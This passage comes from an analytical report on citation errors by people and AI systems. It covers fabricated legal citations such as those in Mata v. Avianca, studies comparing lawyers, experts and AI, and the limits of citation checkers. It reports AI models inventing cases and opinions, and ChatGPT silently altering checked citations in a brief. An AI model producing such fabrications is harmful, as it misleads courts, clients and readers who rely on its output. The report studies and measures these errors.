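| 17% | İlter's withdrawn figure | 95% |

If the original figure of 17% had been correct, nearly every flag would have been right. With a figure of 0.14%, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.13% for even half of the flags to be right.

Real audits have had the same problem. The automatic stage of İlter's new audit produced 49 candidates, of which only five were fabricated, and it missed the other eight fabricated ones. Sakai and colleagues flagged 2,950 papers and confirmed a fabrication in 295 (10%).

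In their data, several flagged citations in one paper were much stronger evidence of fabrication than a single one. Only 5% of papers with one flagged citation contained a fake, compared with 61% of those with four and all of those with nine or more. Extraction errors seldom affected many citations in the same paper.

A 1% false alarm rate is also lower than current tools achieve. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five tools on 104 references from three documents. The tools wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the 71 sound references. At those rates, fewer than one flag in 300 would be correct in papers like İlter's, though the sample is small and ordinary papers may be easier to process.

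These tools can still save an editor time, since checking 1,132 flagged references by hand is much easier than checking 100,000. But the number of flags is a poor estimate of the number of fabricated references. In the example above, it would be eight times too high.

### *Mata v. Avianca* and the cases that followed

The best-known fabricated citations in court come from *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers, who said their limited legal research subscription made it hard to find federal cases, used ChatGPT to research their response to the airline's motion to dismiss. They cited at least six decisions that didn't exist, including "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines". When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the claimant's lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up.

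In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel found that the lawyers in *Mata* had acted in bad faith and fined them and their firm $5,000. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes him as writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". The filings also misrepresented real cases, according to the entry in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions.

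Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025. It held 149 cases by early June of that year (eDiscovery Today, *AI Hallucination Cases*, 2025) and 1,455 by 17 May 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives a total of 2,334 in late November. A separate British list, which includes suspected cases, reached 100 in October (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

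Hicks reports that most of the cases in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves. That count doesn't adjust for how many documents each group files or how often each uses AI, so it doesn't show that self-represented people are more careless than lawyers. Both groups had mostly used chatbots, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

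### Why the database gives no rate per filing

Charlotin generally includes a case in the database only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods. A fabricated citation therefore gets in only if someone notices it, a judge mentions it in a decision and Charlotin learns of the decision. The database doesn't show what share of affected cases get that far, so its 2,334 known cases would represent about 23,000 if the share is one in ten, or about 233,000 if it is one in 100.

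The number of filings that could have contained AI inventions is unknown too. When the database had 719 cases, Social Science Space suggested that they might be a tiny share of American litigation. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of the civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection, filed in two California counties in 2026. The small number of known cases could mean that fabrications are rare even in AI-assisted filings, or that courts miss most of them. To find out, researchers would have to take a random sample of recent filings and look up every citation.

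The database also can't be compared directly with the audits of papers. One entry may cover many fake citations or several filings, and Charlotin includes false quotations and misrepresented cases as well as invented ones.

Trends in the count are hard to interpret for the same reasons. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth by 23 November. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools for the decline and says, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

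He may well be right about the models, since the newest ones invent far fewer legal citations. But the latest quarters are probably incomplete. The database grew by 879 cases between 17 May and 23 November, while the quarterly figures imply only about 700 for that period if the second quarter's cases were evenly spread. The rest were presumably older decisions that Charlotin found later, so the recent figures are likely to rise too. Judges may also write less often about fake citations now that they are familiar, which would lower the count even if lawyers and litigants filed just as many.

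## People and AI compared on the same tasks and the same scale

A few studies have given people and AI systems the same research task. AI systems that could look things up usually did about as well as the people or better. Most of these studies graded whole answers, and few counted citation errors separately. Many more studies have measured citation errors in people or AI alone, but the human figures mostly come from finished publications and the AI figures mostly come from unedited output.

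### Lawyers and AI products on 200 questions

The main legal comparison is *VLAIR*, published in October 2025 by Vals AI, a company that tests AI models. Law firms wrote about 200 questions on American law, along with reference answers. Lawyers from one firm answered the questions using any research tool except generative AI. ChatGPT and three AI legal research tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) answered the same questions. Lawyers and law librarians then graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

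The lawyers scored 69% overall, and the AI products scored between 74% and 78%. Accuracy counted for half of each score. The lawyers got 71% for accuracy and each AI product got about 80%, according to the legal technology site LawNext.

Another 40% of the score was for "authoritativeness", which depended on the sources cited. The three legal tools averaged 76% and ChatGPT got 70%. Every AI product beat the lawyers on this measure too, and the lawyers' other scores imply they got between 57% and 70%.

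Graders gave full marks to an answer that cited the sources in the reference answer and fewer to one that relied on a real but weaker authority, so an authoritativeness score is not a citation error rate. In one example, the lawyers scored 18% overall on whether the Federal Trade Commission can regulate nonprofit organisations, because they left out the exceptions and cited a single court ruling that the graders didn't consider authoritative. A medical rater checking that citation would have asked only whether the ruling supported the sentence it was cited for.

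Vals AI thinks the lawyers also lost marks because they wrote shorter answers, which could omit parts of the reference answer. Grading legal research against a reference answer is reasonable, but it means the lawyers' lower scores don't show that they misreported more sources.

Some of the published margins are hard to reconcile with the overall gap. The AI products reportedly beat the lawyers on 150 questions by an average of 31 points, and where the lawyers did better, their lead averaged nine points. Those figures imply that the AI products led by about 21 points overall, but the actual gap was five to nine points.

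The choice of products is a bigger concern. Vals AI lets companies withdraw before publication, and vLex, which makes the legal tool Vincent AI, did so. vLex told LawNext that the benchmark wasn't designed for enterprise tools. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, whose products Magesh and colleagues had tested, never took part. At least one remaining company was a Vals AI customer. Blind grading makes favouritism towards a customer difficult, but it can't correct for products missing from the results.

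The study also left out the task of finding authority for a particular argument, which the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* were doing when ChatGPT invented cases for them.

### Law students with and without AI

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that counted hallucinations. Schwarcz cites the trial in arguing that lawyers with AI should be compared with lawyers without it. In the trial, 127 law students each completed six assignments of the kind a junior lawyer might get. They did two without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and two with Vincent AI, which retrieves legal documents.

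vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025), a press release, quotes the counts from the trial's working paper. The researchers found 11 hallucinations in the work done with o1-preview, three in the work done with Vincent AI and four in the work done without AI. If every student finished every assignment, there were 254 assignments in each group, so the rates were about 4%, 1% and 2% per assignment.

vLex emphasised that its tool had produced fewer hallucinations than people. A difference between three and four is no evidence of that. Even the gap between 11 and four could be luck. If hallucinations occur independently, two equally reliable groups would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time. The journal version's abstract makes the more careful claim that Vincent AI "avoids introducing more hallucinations".

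Students working without AI produced four hallucinations, though people rarely use that word for human work. Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* describes the hallucinations as made-up facts, so some may not have been citations. Johnston writes in *Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG)* that some of o1-preview's hallucinations were "entirely fabricated" cases. The totals don't show whether any student working without AI also invented a case.

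The students could also correct the AI's mistakes before handing in their work, so the trial measured people using AI. This is closer to how lawyers work than a test of unedited AI answers, but a model's own error rate could have been much higher than the rate in the submitted assignments.

### Wikipedia and expert answers from 2024

Two comparisons from 2024 examined citations in scientific writing, though the models are now old. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, tested PaperQA2, an agent that searches for papers and gathers evidence from them before answering. They used it to write 240 encyclopedia articles on human genes, a project called WikiCrow, and compared these with the Wikipedia articles on the same genes. Experts checked a sample of statements against the cited sources without knowing whether each statement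 came from WikiCrow or Wikipedia.

| | WikiCrow | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Statements graded, after exclusions | 171 | 169 |
| No citation | 3.5% | 13.6% |
| Citation doesn't support the statement | 13.5% | 24.9% |
| Unsupported, as a share of cited statements | 13.9% | 28.8% |

The last row is the closest to a quotation error rate. WikiCrow did about twice as well as Wikipedia, a difference too large to be due to chance. The researchers also sorted the unsupported statements by cause. In 12 of WikiCrow's unsupported statements and 26 of Wikipedia's, the writer had contradicted, stretched or gone beyond the sources. Most of the rest were probably true but had the wrong citation.

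Wikipedia is a useful human baseline for an encyclopedia but a weak one for scholarship. Its articles have many volunteer authors, and an editor can change a sentence without rereading the source cited for it.

Skarlinski and colleagues also compared PaperQA2 with biologists on 248 multiple-choice questions whose answers were deep in the text of recent papers. The biologists had about a week and full internet access, and were paid for correct answers. PaperQA2 answered 66.0% of the questions correctly, and the biologists 67.7%. But PaperQA2 declined to answer more often, so it gave wrong answers to only about 12% of the questions, compared with about 24% for the biologists.

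The other 2024 comparison involved OpenScholar, a system that retrieves passages from 45 million open-access papers. In *OpenScholar*, Asai, He and colleagues (2024) had PhD students and postdoctoral researchers write 108 cited answers to questions in their own fields, spending about an hour on each. Sixteen experts compared these with AI answers. They preferred OpenScholar's answers 51% of the time when it used a small model trained for the purpose and 70% of the time when it used GPT-4o.

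The AI answers were at least twice as long as the human ones, which could have swayed the experts. But when the researchers cut a sample of the GPT-4o version's answers to about the human length, experts still preferred the AI answer or called it a tie for 75% of the questions, compared with 77% for the full-length answers.

These preferences are poor evidence about citations, because people evidently like a well-organised answer even when they haven't checked whether its sources exist. The experts also preferred GPT-4o without retrieval 32% of the time, although in a separate test it had made up 79% of the papers it cited in computer science and 95% in biomedicine. In a sample of 59 explanations for their choices, the experts mentioned citations as a key factor in only 9%.

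Asai and colleagues state that OpenScholar's citation accuracy is "on par with human experts". The claim also appears in the headline of the University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026). On the questions that had expert answers, OpenScholar's citation scores ranged from 37.5 to 54.7 out of 100, depending on the model. If the experts scored about the same, the measure must be very strict. It checks each sentence separately, and the researchers concede that it penalises sentences whose support is in an adjacent citation.

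### Headache specialists in 2026

A newer study, *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026), recorded what kinds of errors experts and AI made. Ten specialists each wrote a short cited summary answering one clinical question, and three AI models answered the same questions using abstracts retrieved from PubMed. The specialists then assessed one another's summaries and the AI ones without knowing which were which, taking one point off a starting score of ten for each flaw.

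The specialists averaged 9.14 for correctness, and Sonnet, one of Anthropic's Claude models, averaged 9.12. The other two models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, scored 8.16 and 8.56.

| Points lost per summary | Specialists | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreting the literature | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Fabricated content or citations | 0.68 | 0.30 |

The 0.68 and 0.58 figures come from subtracting the published deductions from the total, which assumes the deductions are additive. On that assumption, Sonnet misread its sources about three times as often as the specialists, while the specialists lost more points for material the reviewers thought was made up. Sonnet lost no points for fabricated citations.

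Experienced doctors seem unlikely to have invented evidence. They may have drawn on clinical experience without giving a source, and reviewers who couldn't find support for a statement may have deducted a point. The study is also small. Each summary had five reviewers, so several could deduct a point for the same bad sentence.

Even so, the results suggest that an overall tie can hide quite different errors. Sonnet would be the better choice here for avoiding invented sources, and the specialists for avoiding misreported ones.

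### When the human answer is the answer key

Many other comparisons can't measure human error because they assume that the human got everything right. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, November 2026) tested AI tools against a published review of 102 articles on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. It counted any departure from the human review's database as an AI error. The tools wrongly classed between 40% and 79% of passing mentions of the plume as substantial discussions. Another meteorologist might also have disagreed with some of the review's classifications, but the study had no way to show this.

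Software can check quotations without a human answer key by searching the articles for the words. The researchers gave three tools the full articles and asked for a quotation from each article. All 100 quotations from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and all 101 from Claude Code were word for word. Google's NotebookLM altered the wording in seven of its 101. Codex also got every page number right and Claude Code got 98 of 101 right, but NotebookLM gave the right page for only 42 of its 94 exact quotations.

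NotebookLM did worse when it had to write a review. It used only two quotations. One had the wrong page number, and the other was a sentence from a referee's comment on the manuscript and did not appear in the cited article.

One of the AI-written reviews also described the plume as warm and moist. Several of the articles do the same, but the 1968 paper that first described the mechanism places warm, dry air above a moist layer. An AI tool can report its sources faithfully and still repeat an earlier scholarly error.

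People and AI given the same task may not cite the same works, either. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research*, a 2026 comparison of reference lists in physics and astronomy, a human expert and ChatGPT-4o produced 396 different references, of which 17 appeared on both lists. If one list contains mostly famous papers and the other mostly obscure ones, part of any difference in error rates will come from the choice of papers. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) found few fabrications by models from mid-2025 but many mismatched details.

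### The separate figures in one table

The shared tasks produced few citation error rates, so most comparisons have to combine studies that measured people and AI separately. The table lists the main figures, with a blank where no study has a reasonably comparable one.

| Error | People | Who checked | AI | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong details in a real reference | Wager and Middleton: 38% of references (median), mostly 1990s and early 2000s | Researchers | Topaz and colleagues: wrong author list for 48.3% of real papers, models from 2023 to 2026 | Researchers, against database records |
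| Fabricated scholarly reference | | | *GhostCite*: 14.2% to 94.9% of references, 2025 models without search | Software, with a sample checked by hand |
| Fabricated case citation | Liu and colleagues: about 0.2% of case citations, 2012 to 2021 | GPT-5, then researchers | Liu and colleagues: 1.23% to 6.57% of case citations, models from 2024 and 2025 | Researchers, in legal databases |
| Any quotation error | Baethge and Jergas: 16.9% of quotations, 1984 to 2022 | Human raters | | |
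| Major quotation error | Baethge and Jergas: 8.0% of quotations, 1984 to 2022 | Human raters | Skarlinski and colleagues: 13.9% of cited statements, 2024 | Human experts |
| | | | Onweller and colleagues: 23% to 61% of pairs of claims and pages, 2026 | AI judge |
| Secondary quotation | Baethge and Jergas: 5.3% of quotations, 1984 to 2022 | Human raters | | |
| Verbatim misquote | | | Al Kalbani and colleagues: 0% to 7% of quotations, 2026 | Software |
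| Citing retracted work | Mohasel Arjomandi: about 0.5% of papers, 2000 to 2023 | Researchers, matching databases | | |
| False or unsupported legal answer | | | Magesh and colleagues: 17% to 33% of questions, 2024 | Human raters |

Only three kinds of error have a figure for both people and AI, and none of the pairs is fully comparable. The human figure for wrong details, 38%, includes trivial errors such as a wrong page number, while the AI figure covers only authors' names and comes from models writing from memory.

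The 0.2% for lawyers is a rough estimate based on three wrong volume numbers in citations of real cases, and the true rate of such slips is probably higher.

For major quotation errors, the human raters and the AI judge may not have been equally strict. Skarlinski and colleagues found that Wikipedia's citations failed at more than three times the rate Baethge and Jergas found for medical journals. Wikipedia may be that much worse, or the experts grading it may have been stricter. A comparison within one study, such as WikiCrow against Wikipedia, is therefore more trustworthy than one between studies in different rows of a table.

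### A paper with 40 references

A typical paper with 40 references and 1.56 quotations per reference has about 62 quotations. At human error rates, about ten of these are wrong (16.9%) and about five are seriously wrong (8.0%).

For a particular journal, the prediction interval of 5% to 46% would give 3 to 29 wrong quotations in a paper of the same length.

If errors were independent, a paper with 62 quotations would have only about a 0.6% chance of containing no major error (0.92 to the power of 62). The real chance is probably higher because some authors are more careful than others. The average is about five major errors per paper however the errors are distributed.

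An AI-written paper of this length with WikiCrow's error rate would have about nine unsupported quotations. That is nearly twice the human number, but nobody would have edited the AI paper.

### A brief with 20 citations

Even one fabricated case in a brief matters, so the chance that a brief contains any is more useful than the fabrication rate per citation, p. For a brief with 20 independent citations, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^20.

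By this calculation, the chance that a draft contains at least one fake citation is 22% at the best GPT-4o release's rate of 1.23%, and 74% at GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57%. A lawyer who filed unchecked drafts from GPT-5.1 would therefore usually file at least one fake.

Newer models may do much better. GPT-6.1 Terra invented 0.2% of the sections it cited in a November 2026 test on Thai statutes, and at that rate the chance falls to about 4%. But statutes are easier to cite from memory than cases, so 4% is probably too low for a brief that relies on case law.

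The independence assumption matters a great deal because fabrications can cluster by topic. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a test on heart disease research, ChatGPT-5 fabricated ten references. Nine were on one topic, an emerging field that also required the longest list. A brief on an obscure point of law could easily contain several fakes while one on a familiar point contains none.

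Suppose only one brief in five is on a subject the model handles badly, and all the fabrications occur in those briefs. The average rate per citation stays the same, but the results change considerably.

| Average rate per citation | Chance of at least one, if independent | Chance of at least one, if confined to a fifth of briefs | Average number of fakes per brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.23% | 22% | 14% | 0.25 |
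| 6.57% | 74% | 20% | 1.3 |

For briefs of the same length, variation like this always makes the chance lower than the independent formula gives, so the 22% and 74% are best read as upper estimates. But clustering doesn't reduce the total number of fakes. At the higher rate, each affected brief in this example would contain between six and seven fakes.

### Finished work and raw output

The biggest problem with the common table is that it compares finished human work mostly with models' first answers. The 8.0% is what remained after authors, reviewers and editors had had the chance to correct mistakes.

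Someone would have to check an AI draft to bring its citation error rate down to that of finished human work. If a share e of the draft's citations are wrong and the human rate is h, the reviewer must fix at least a fraction 1 − h/e of the errors.

| AI draft | Error rate in the draft | Human rate to match | Share of errors the reviewer must fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiCrow, unsupported statements | 13.9% | 8.0% | 42% |
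| Claude Opus 4.5, unsupported claims | 23.2% | 8.0% | 66% |
| GPT-5 Mini, unsupported claims | 61.1% | 8.0% | 87% |
| Best GPT-4o release, fabricated cases | 1.23% | 0.2% | 84% |
| GPT-5.1, fabricated cases | 6.57% | 0.2% | 97% |

The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini are probably too high, because AI judges reject many sound citations. The last two rows are demanding, but a fabricated case is much easier to find than an unsupported claim.

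The human advantage probably owes more to the care that authors take while writing than to anything that happens after they submit. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 85.3% of the fabricated references in preprints survived into the published versions. If journals are no better at removing major quotation errors, which are harder to spot, the human rate of those errors before review would be only a little over 9%. A model's raw answer gets neither an author's care nor a journal's review, unless the system checks its own citations before replying.

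Shared tasks avoid part of this problem, because the lawyers' answers and the specialists' summaries hadn't been through a journal or a court either. But these studies may make people look worse than they are in their real work. A lawyer answering test questions has no client to lose, and an expert with an hour to write an answer will cite less carefully than one writing an article under their own name.

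The law-student trial is the only one of these studies that compared finished work done with and without AI, and it found only 18 hallucinations in total. A trial that counted quotation errors could be small because these errors are common. Researchers would need about 550 quotations in each group, or roughly nine papers with 40 references each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 8% and 4%. They would need more in practice because errors cluster by author, but still far fewer than the 32,000 quotations that medical researchers have already checked.

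## How citations are checked, and what the checks miss

Most citation checks test only whether a source exists, not whether it supports the claim. Journals and courts leave much of the work of checking that support to readers and opposing lawyers. AI checkers can help with both kinds of check, but they miss some errors and flag many sound citations. The view that checking matters more than a tool's error rate is therefore more convincing for invented sources than for misreported ones.

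### What journals check

Reading the sources takes a long time. Times Higher Education reports that Smith and Cumberledge spent two months checking citations in general science journals, and that Cumberledge thinks it "unfeasible" for editors or reviewers to check every citation. The article gives the number of citations checked as 500 in one place and about 250 in another, while Smith and Cumberledge's abstract says 250. The larger number may be a mix-up with the 500 articles from which they drew their sample.

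The pair checked 250 citations in two months, or about six per working day. At that pace, a typical paper with 62 quotations would take them two weeks, though they may have been doing other work too.

Checking scientific citations is laborious partly because they seldom say which page supports the claim. One citation that Smith and Cumberledge checked pointed to an old edition of a medical textbook about 1,000 pages long. Lawyers normally include a pincite, which gives the specific page. In one Ohio case described by Liu and colleagues, the court warned that it would disregard citations to case law without one. Cumberledge wants scientists to cite more precisely, which would take little effort for an author who has the right page open.

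Journals put more effort into finding references that don't exist. Five large publishers told Naddaf and Quill that they check references during screening and editing. Naddaf and Quill worked with Grounded AI, a company that sells a reference checker, to screen more than 4,000 of these publishers' works from 2025 and see what still gets through. They then checked the 100 most suspicious works by hand. In 65 they found at least one reference to a work that didn't seem to exist, in 22 the references were genuine, and in 13 they couldn't tell.

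Grounded AI's chief executive, Joe Shockman, says his tool flags about ten times as many citations in submitted manuscripts as in published work, which suggests that publishers catch a large share of the bad ones. Zhao and colleagues found that most fabricated references in preprints remained in the published versions, which seems to conflict with Shockman's account. Both could be right if journals mostly deal with fake references by rejecting the manuscript, since that leaves no published version for Zhao and colleagues to compare.

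Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. She runs reference lists through plagiarism software and checks by hand any entries that only partly match published bibliographies. This presumably works because a genuine reference has usually appeared in full in other papers, while a fake one often combines pieces of several real ones.

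Some publishers' tools also flag irrelevant or retracted sources, but a genuine, relevant and current paper can still contradict the sentence that cites it.

### Forty years of similar advice

To reduce quotation errors, Baethge and Jergas suggest that authors read the whole paper they are citing and not just the abstract, cite the original study instead of a review that mentions it, and put each reference directly beside the claim it supports. They also suggest that editors and reviewers spot-check quotations. Editors could tell authors to expect such checks and ask them to sign a statement that their quotations are correct.

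People have repeatedly recommended several of these remedies, but the error rate has stayed flat since the 1980s, so recommending them hasn't worked. The trend doesn't show whether spot checks work, because it doesn't separate journals that carried them out from journals that didn't.

A small spot check would miss many errors. Suppose five of a paper's 62 quotations contain major errors. An editor who checks five quotations at random has about a 35% chance of finding at least one, and checking ten raises the chance to 60%. Spot checks would be more useful for deterring careless authors, or for choosing which papers need a full check, than for correcting any particular paper.

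A signed statement takes the journal almost no work, but an author who has misunderstood a source will sign it in good faith. Baethge and Jergas also point out that some errors arise when authors revise the text without updating the references. A statement would help with those only if it made authors recheck their sources after the last revision.

### Tools that check reference lists

Software can look up a whole reference list in minutes, but someone then has to deal with the false alarms. Badalova and Mayr tested five tools, and their full results show how many problems each one caught and how many sound references it flagged.

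| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one problem, but it flagged half of the sound references. HalRef did no better than chance, since it flagged 73% of the problem references and 75% of the sound ones. It is designed for papers in the format of one group of language technology conferences, so other layouts may have caused errors. HalluCiteChecker searches only three databases, which mostly cover computing, physics and mathematics, so it would probably not find a real paper in another field.

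The ranking could easily change with other documents, because one document supplied 26 of the 33 problem references. But the causes of the false alarms are general. The tools misread references in PDF files, and their databases have gaps and sometimes incomplete details. Badalova and Mayr conclude that the tools are good enough for a first screening and that a person should make the final decision.

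Having software flag citations for people to check can work at a large conference. Naddaf and Quill report that GPTZero, which makes AI detection tools, screened more than 700,000 citations in papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. It flagged 9,000, or about 1.3%, for people to check. These were in about 1,000 manuscripts, and the organisers rejected any in which they confirmed a hallucinated reference. Checking 9,000 citations is manageable for a conference of this size, but the number of fakes the software missed is unknown.

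### Opposing lawyers and law clerks

Student editors check nearly every footnote in an American law review, but nobody routinely does the same for court filings. The opposing lawyer often does the most thorough check. According to the New York State Bar Association, opposing counsel discovered the fabrications in both *LeTennier* and *Flycatcher*. In *Flycatcher* they reported 13 fake citations and eight real cases with invented quotations, so they had evidently checked quotations against the decisions as well as looking up the case names.

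When the other side has no lawyer, there is no opposing counsel to check the citations. Law360 describes a wage case in which the employer failed to appear and Judge Hall awarded the employee more than $214,000. The employer's owner then appeared without a lawyer and asked the judge to set the judgment aside. The employee's lawyer opposed the request in a filing that contained hallucinated citations. Judge Hall wrote that the danger was "especially felt here" because no adversary could alert the court to the false citations.

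Opposing lawyers also have to be paid for checking citations. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer who had filed false AI citations to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them. They got the money only after trying to collect it directly and getting what the judge called the "runaround". A client with a small claim could hardly afford to pay for such work in advance.

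If the opponent misses a fake case, the job falls to the judge and the law clerks, who help judges research and write decisions. Liu and colleagues cite several rulings in which courts said that opponents, clerks and judges are badly placed to do this checking. An invented case can take especially long to check, because a clerk who can't find it has to keep looking until satisfied that it doesn't exist.

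### Citators

A lawyer who has found and read a real case still needs to know whether it is good law. To check, lawyers use citators, which list later decisions citing the case and warn if any overruled or criticised it. The best known are Shepard's, from LexisNexis, and KeyCite, from Westlaw.

Citators make mistakes too. In a 2018 study, the law librarian Paul Hellyer examined decisions that at least one of three citators had labelled as treating an earlier case negatively. Shepard's and KeyCite each missed or mislabelled about a third of these negative treatments, and Bloomberg Law's BCite more than two thirds. Many negative treatments only criticise or limit a case, so these rates don't show how often citators miss an overruling. The sample also couldn't include treatments that all three had missed, so the true rates could be higher.

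A lawyer who sees no warning in a citator has good but not conclusive evidence that a case is still good law. People who can't pay for a citator have less evidence, because the free database CourtListener doesn't show whether a case is still good law.

### AI checkers for legal briefs

Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, the test that revealed 17 human errors in old briefs, to find out whether AI could take over some of this work. Its 1,300 items are the 1,000 brief excerpts and 300 AI-written statements of what cases decided. The planted errors were nonexistent citations, case names that didn't match the cited volume and page, wrong pincites, misquotations and misstated holdings. Some were very small, such as citing page 511 instead of page 514.

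Each model had tools for searching legal databases and the web, and could take up to 30 steps per excerpt. It kept a running record of which citations it considered correct, wrong or still undecided. The test also included Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.8 with its own software and similar search tools. The last two columns below show approximate counts for every 100 errors in the test, calculated from the published recall and precision.

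| Checker | Recall | Precision | Errors missed | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with search tools | 84.4% | 40.8% | 16 | 122 |
| GPT-5 without them | 58.2% | 36.9% | 42 | 100 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% | 37 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search tools | 66.9% | 16.9% | 33 | 329 |

Claude Code scored 68.8% on F1, which combines precision and recall with equal weight, and GPT-5 scored 55.0%. But false flags and missed errors are rarely equally serious. A lawyer about to file a brief should probably prefer GPT-5, since a false flag takes a few minutes to check and a missed error can lead to a sanction. A clerk screening hundreds of filings might prefer Claude Code. The comparison doesn't show which model is better, because the two ran in different software.

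GPT-5's recall also depended on the type of error. It caught every nonexistent citation, 95.2% of misquotations and 83.2% of misstated holdings, but only 52.8% of wrong pincites. No model found wrong pincites reliably. To check a pincite, a model needs a copy of the decision with the official page numbers. Those numbers come from commercial publishers, and free databases often lack them. Of the decisions the models retrieved, 19.9% had no page numbers or no usable text.

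The 83.2% for misstated holdings probably overstates how well the checker works. Only 42 of the 300 AI-written statements were accurate, so a checker that rejected all 300 would have been right 86% of the time. In the brief excerpts, Liu and colleagues changed holdings to make them incorrect, whereas a lawyer or an AI model may only stretch what a court said.

Real briefs are also harder to check in other ways. About a quarter of the citations in the full dataset contained errors. The share should be much smaller in an ordinary brief, so a larger share of the flags would be false. The excerpts had a median of two citations, while the longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected had more than 1,000. Even on these short excerpts, GPT-5 ran out of steps 29.5% of the time, partly because it kept repeating failed searches.

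### Why real cases look fake

Many false alarms come from real cases that a database doesn't hold, because some checkers treat any failed search as a sign of invention.

The LePhantomCite test included 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup couldn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated. GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, because it more often searched elsewhere. It confirmed 40 that way and left another 33 undecided. "Undecided" is the right answer when there isn't enough evidence, but a person then has to find the case, possibly in a database that charges for access. Liu and colleagues write that commercial providers routinely bill up to $100 per query.

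A better model can reduce these false alarms, but better access to case law would reduce them more. Canada has a free national database, CanLII, with nearly complete coverage of decisions since 2001. According to one Canadian ruling, finding out whether a case cited by AI exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". American courts can't reasonably expect people without lawyers to do the same check. But CanLII doesn't allow automated agents to use it, as Liu, Stammbach and Henderson note in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*

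The same gap can affect models that check their own work. For example, websites blocked the link-testing program that Rao and colleagues gave to models. Searching before answering has a similar limit, because a model can read only the sources it can access.

### Whether people check AI citations

A good checking method doesn't help if people skip it. Liu and colleagues list cases in which lawyers told the court they hadn't had time to check AI-generated citations carefully. In both *Flycatcher* and *LeTennier*, a lawyer kept filing false citations after learning that earlier ones were fake.

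These are all cases in which checking failed, so they can't show how often people check. Lawyers who verify everything don't appear in sanctions orders. The trial with 127 law students is less affected by this selection. Since 11 hallucinations remained in the work done with o1-preview, some students must have either not checked or missed the errors. But without a count of the errors in the original AI output, we can't tell what share the students removed.

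Williams argues that appropriate use of legal AI depends on how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Williams cites a review of more than fifty studies on how people rely on generative AI, but found no body of evidence on how easily people detect errors in legal work. There also seems to be no research on whether people without lawyers can judge AI-written legal documents. If a firm tried to fill the gap by recording how often its lawyers accept AI drafts without changes, a high rate could mean, as Williams points out, either that the tool is reliable or that the reviewers are lenient.

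A rough calculation from the LePhantomCite results supports the claim that the process matters more than the rate, at least for crude inventions like those in the test. If a person followed up every flag from GPT-5 and corrected every real error, almost no inventions would remain, whether the model had invented 1% or 25% of its cases.

The share of misstated holdings left after checking still depends on how many the draft had to begin with. If 10% of a draft's citations misstate a case and the checker catches 83.2% of them, about 1.7% of the citations remain wrong. A draft that started at 1.5% would be more accurate without any checking. If people look into only half of the checker's flags, the draft that started at 10% would still have nearly 6% wrong.

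### Errors that appear after the check

In *Kosel Equity v. MacGregor*, a 2026 case before the Connecticut Supreme Court, a lawyer checked his citations and then let ChatGPT change them. His client was a landlord who had tried to evict a Middletown tenant for whom a rent increase was in dispute. Midwest Frontier AI's *Kosel Equity, LLC v. MacGregor* reports that the lawyer, Ian Gottlieb, did his research in Lexis, not with AI. He told the court that he had written the drafts himself and checked the citations, according to InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site summarising the *Hartford Courant*'s coverage.

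He then pasted the drafts into ChatGPT. Read (2026) writes in *Attys Regret Unnoticed ChatGPT Errors In Conn. Court Filings* that the lawyers wanted help with duplicate passages, formatting and the court's word limit. ChatGPT altered some of the citations and added new ones. The firm said that "AI had intuitively made changes to the brief" without counsel noticing, according to Government Technology's *Connecticut Supreme Court Asked to Dismiss Case Due to AI*.

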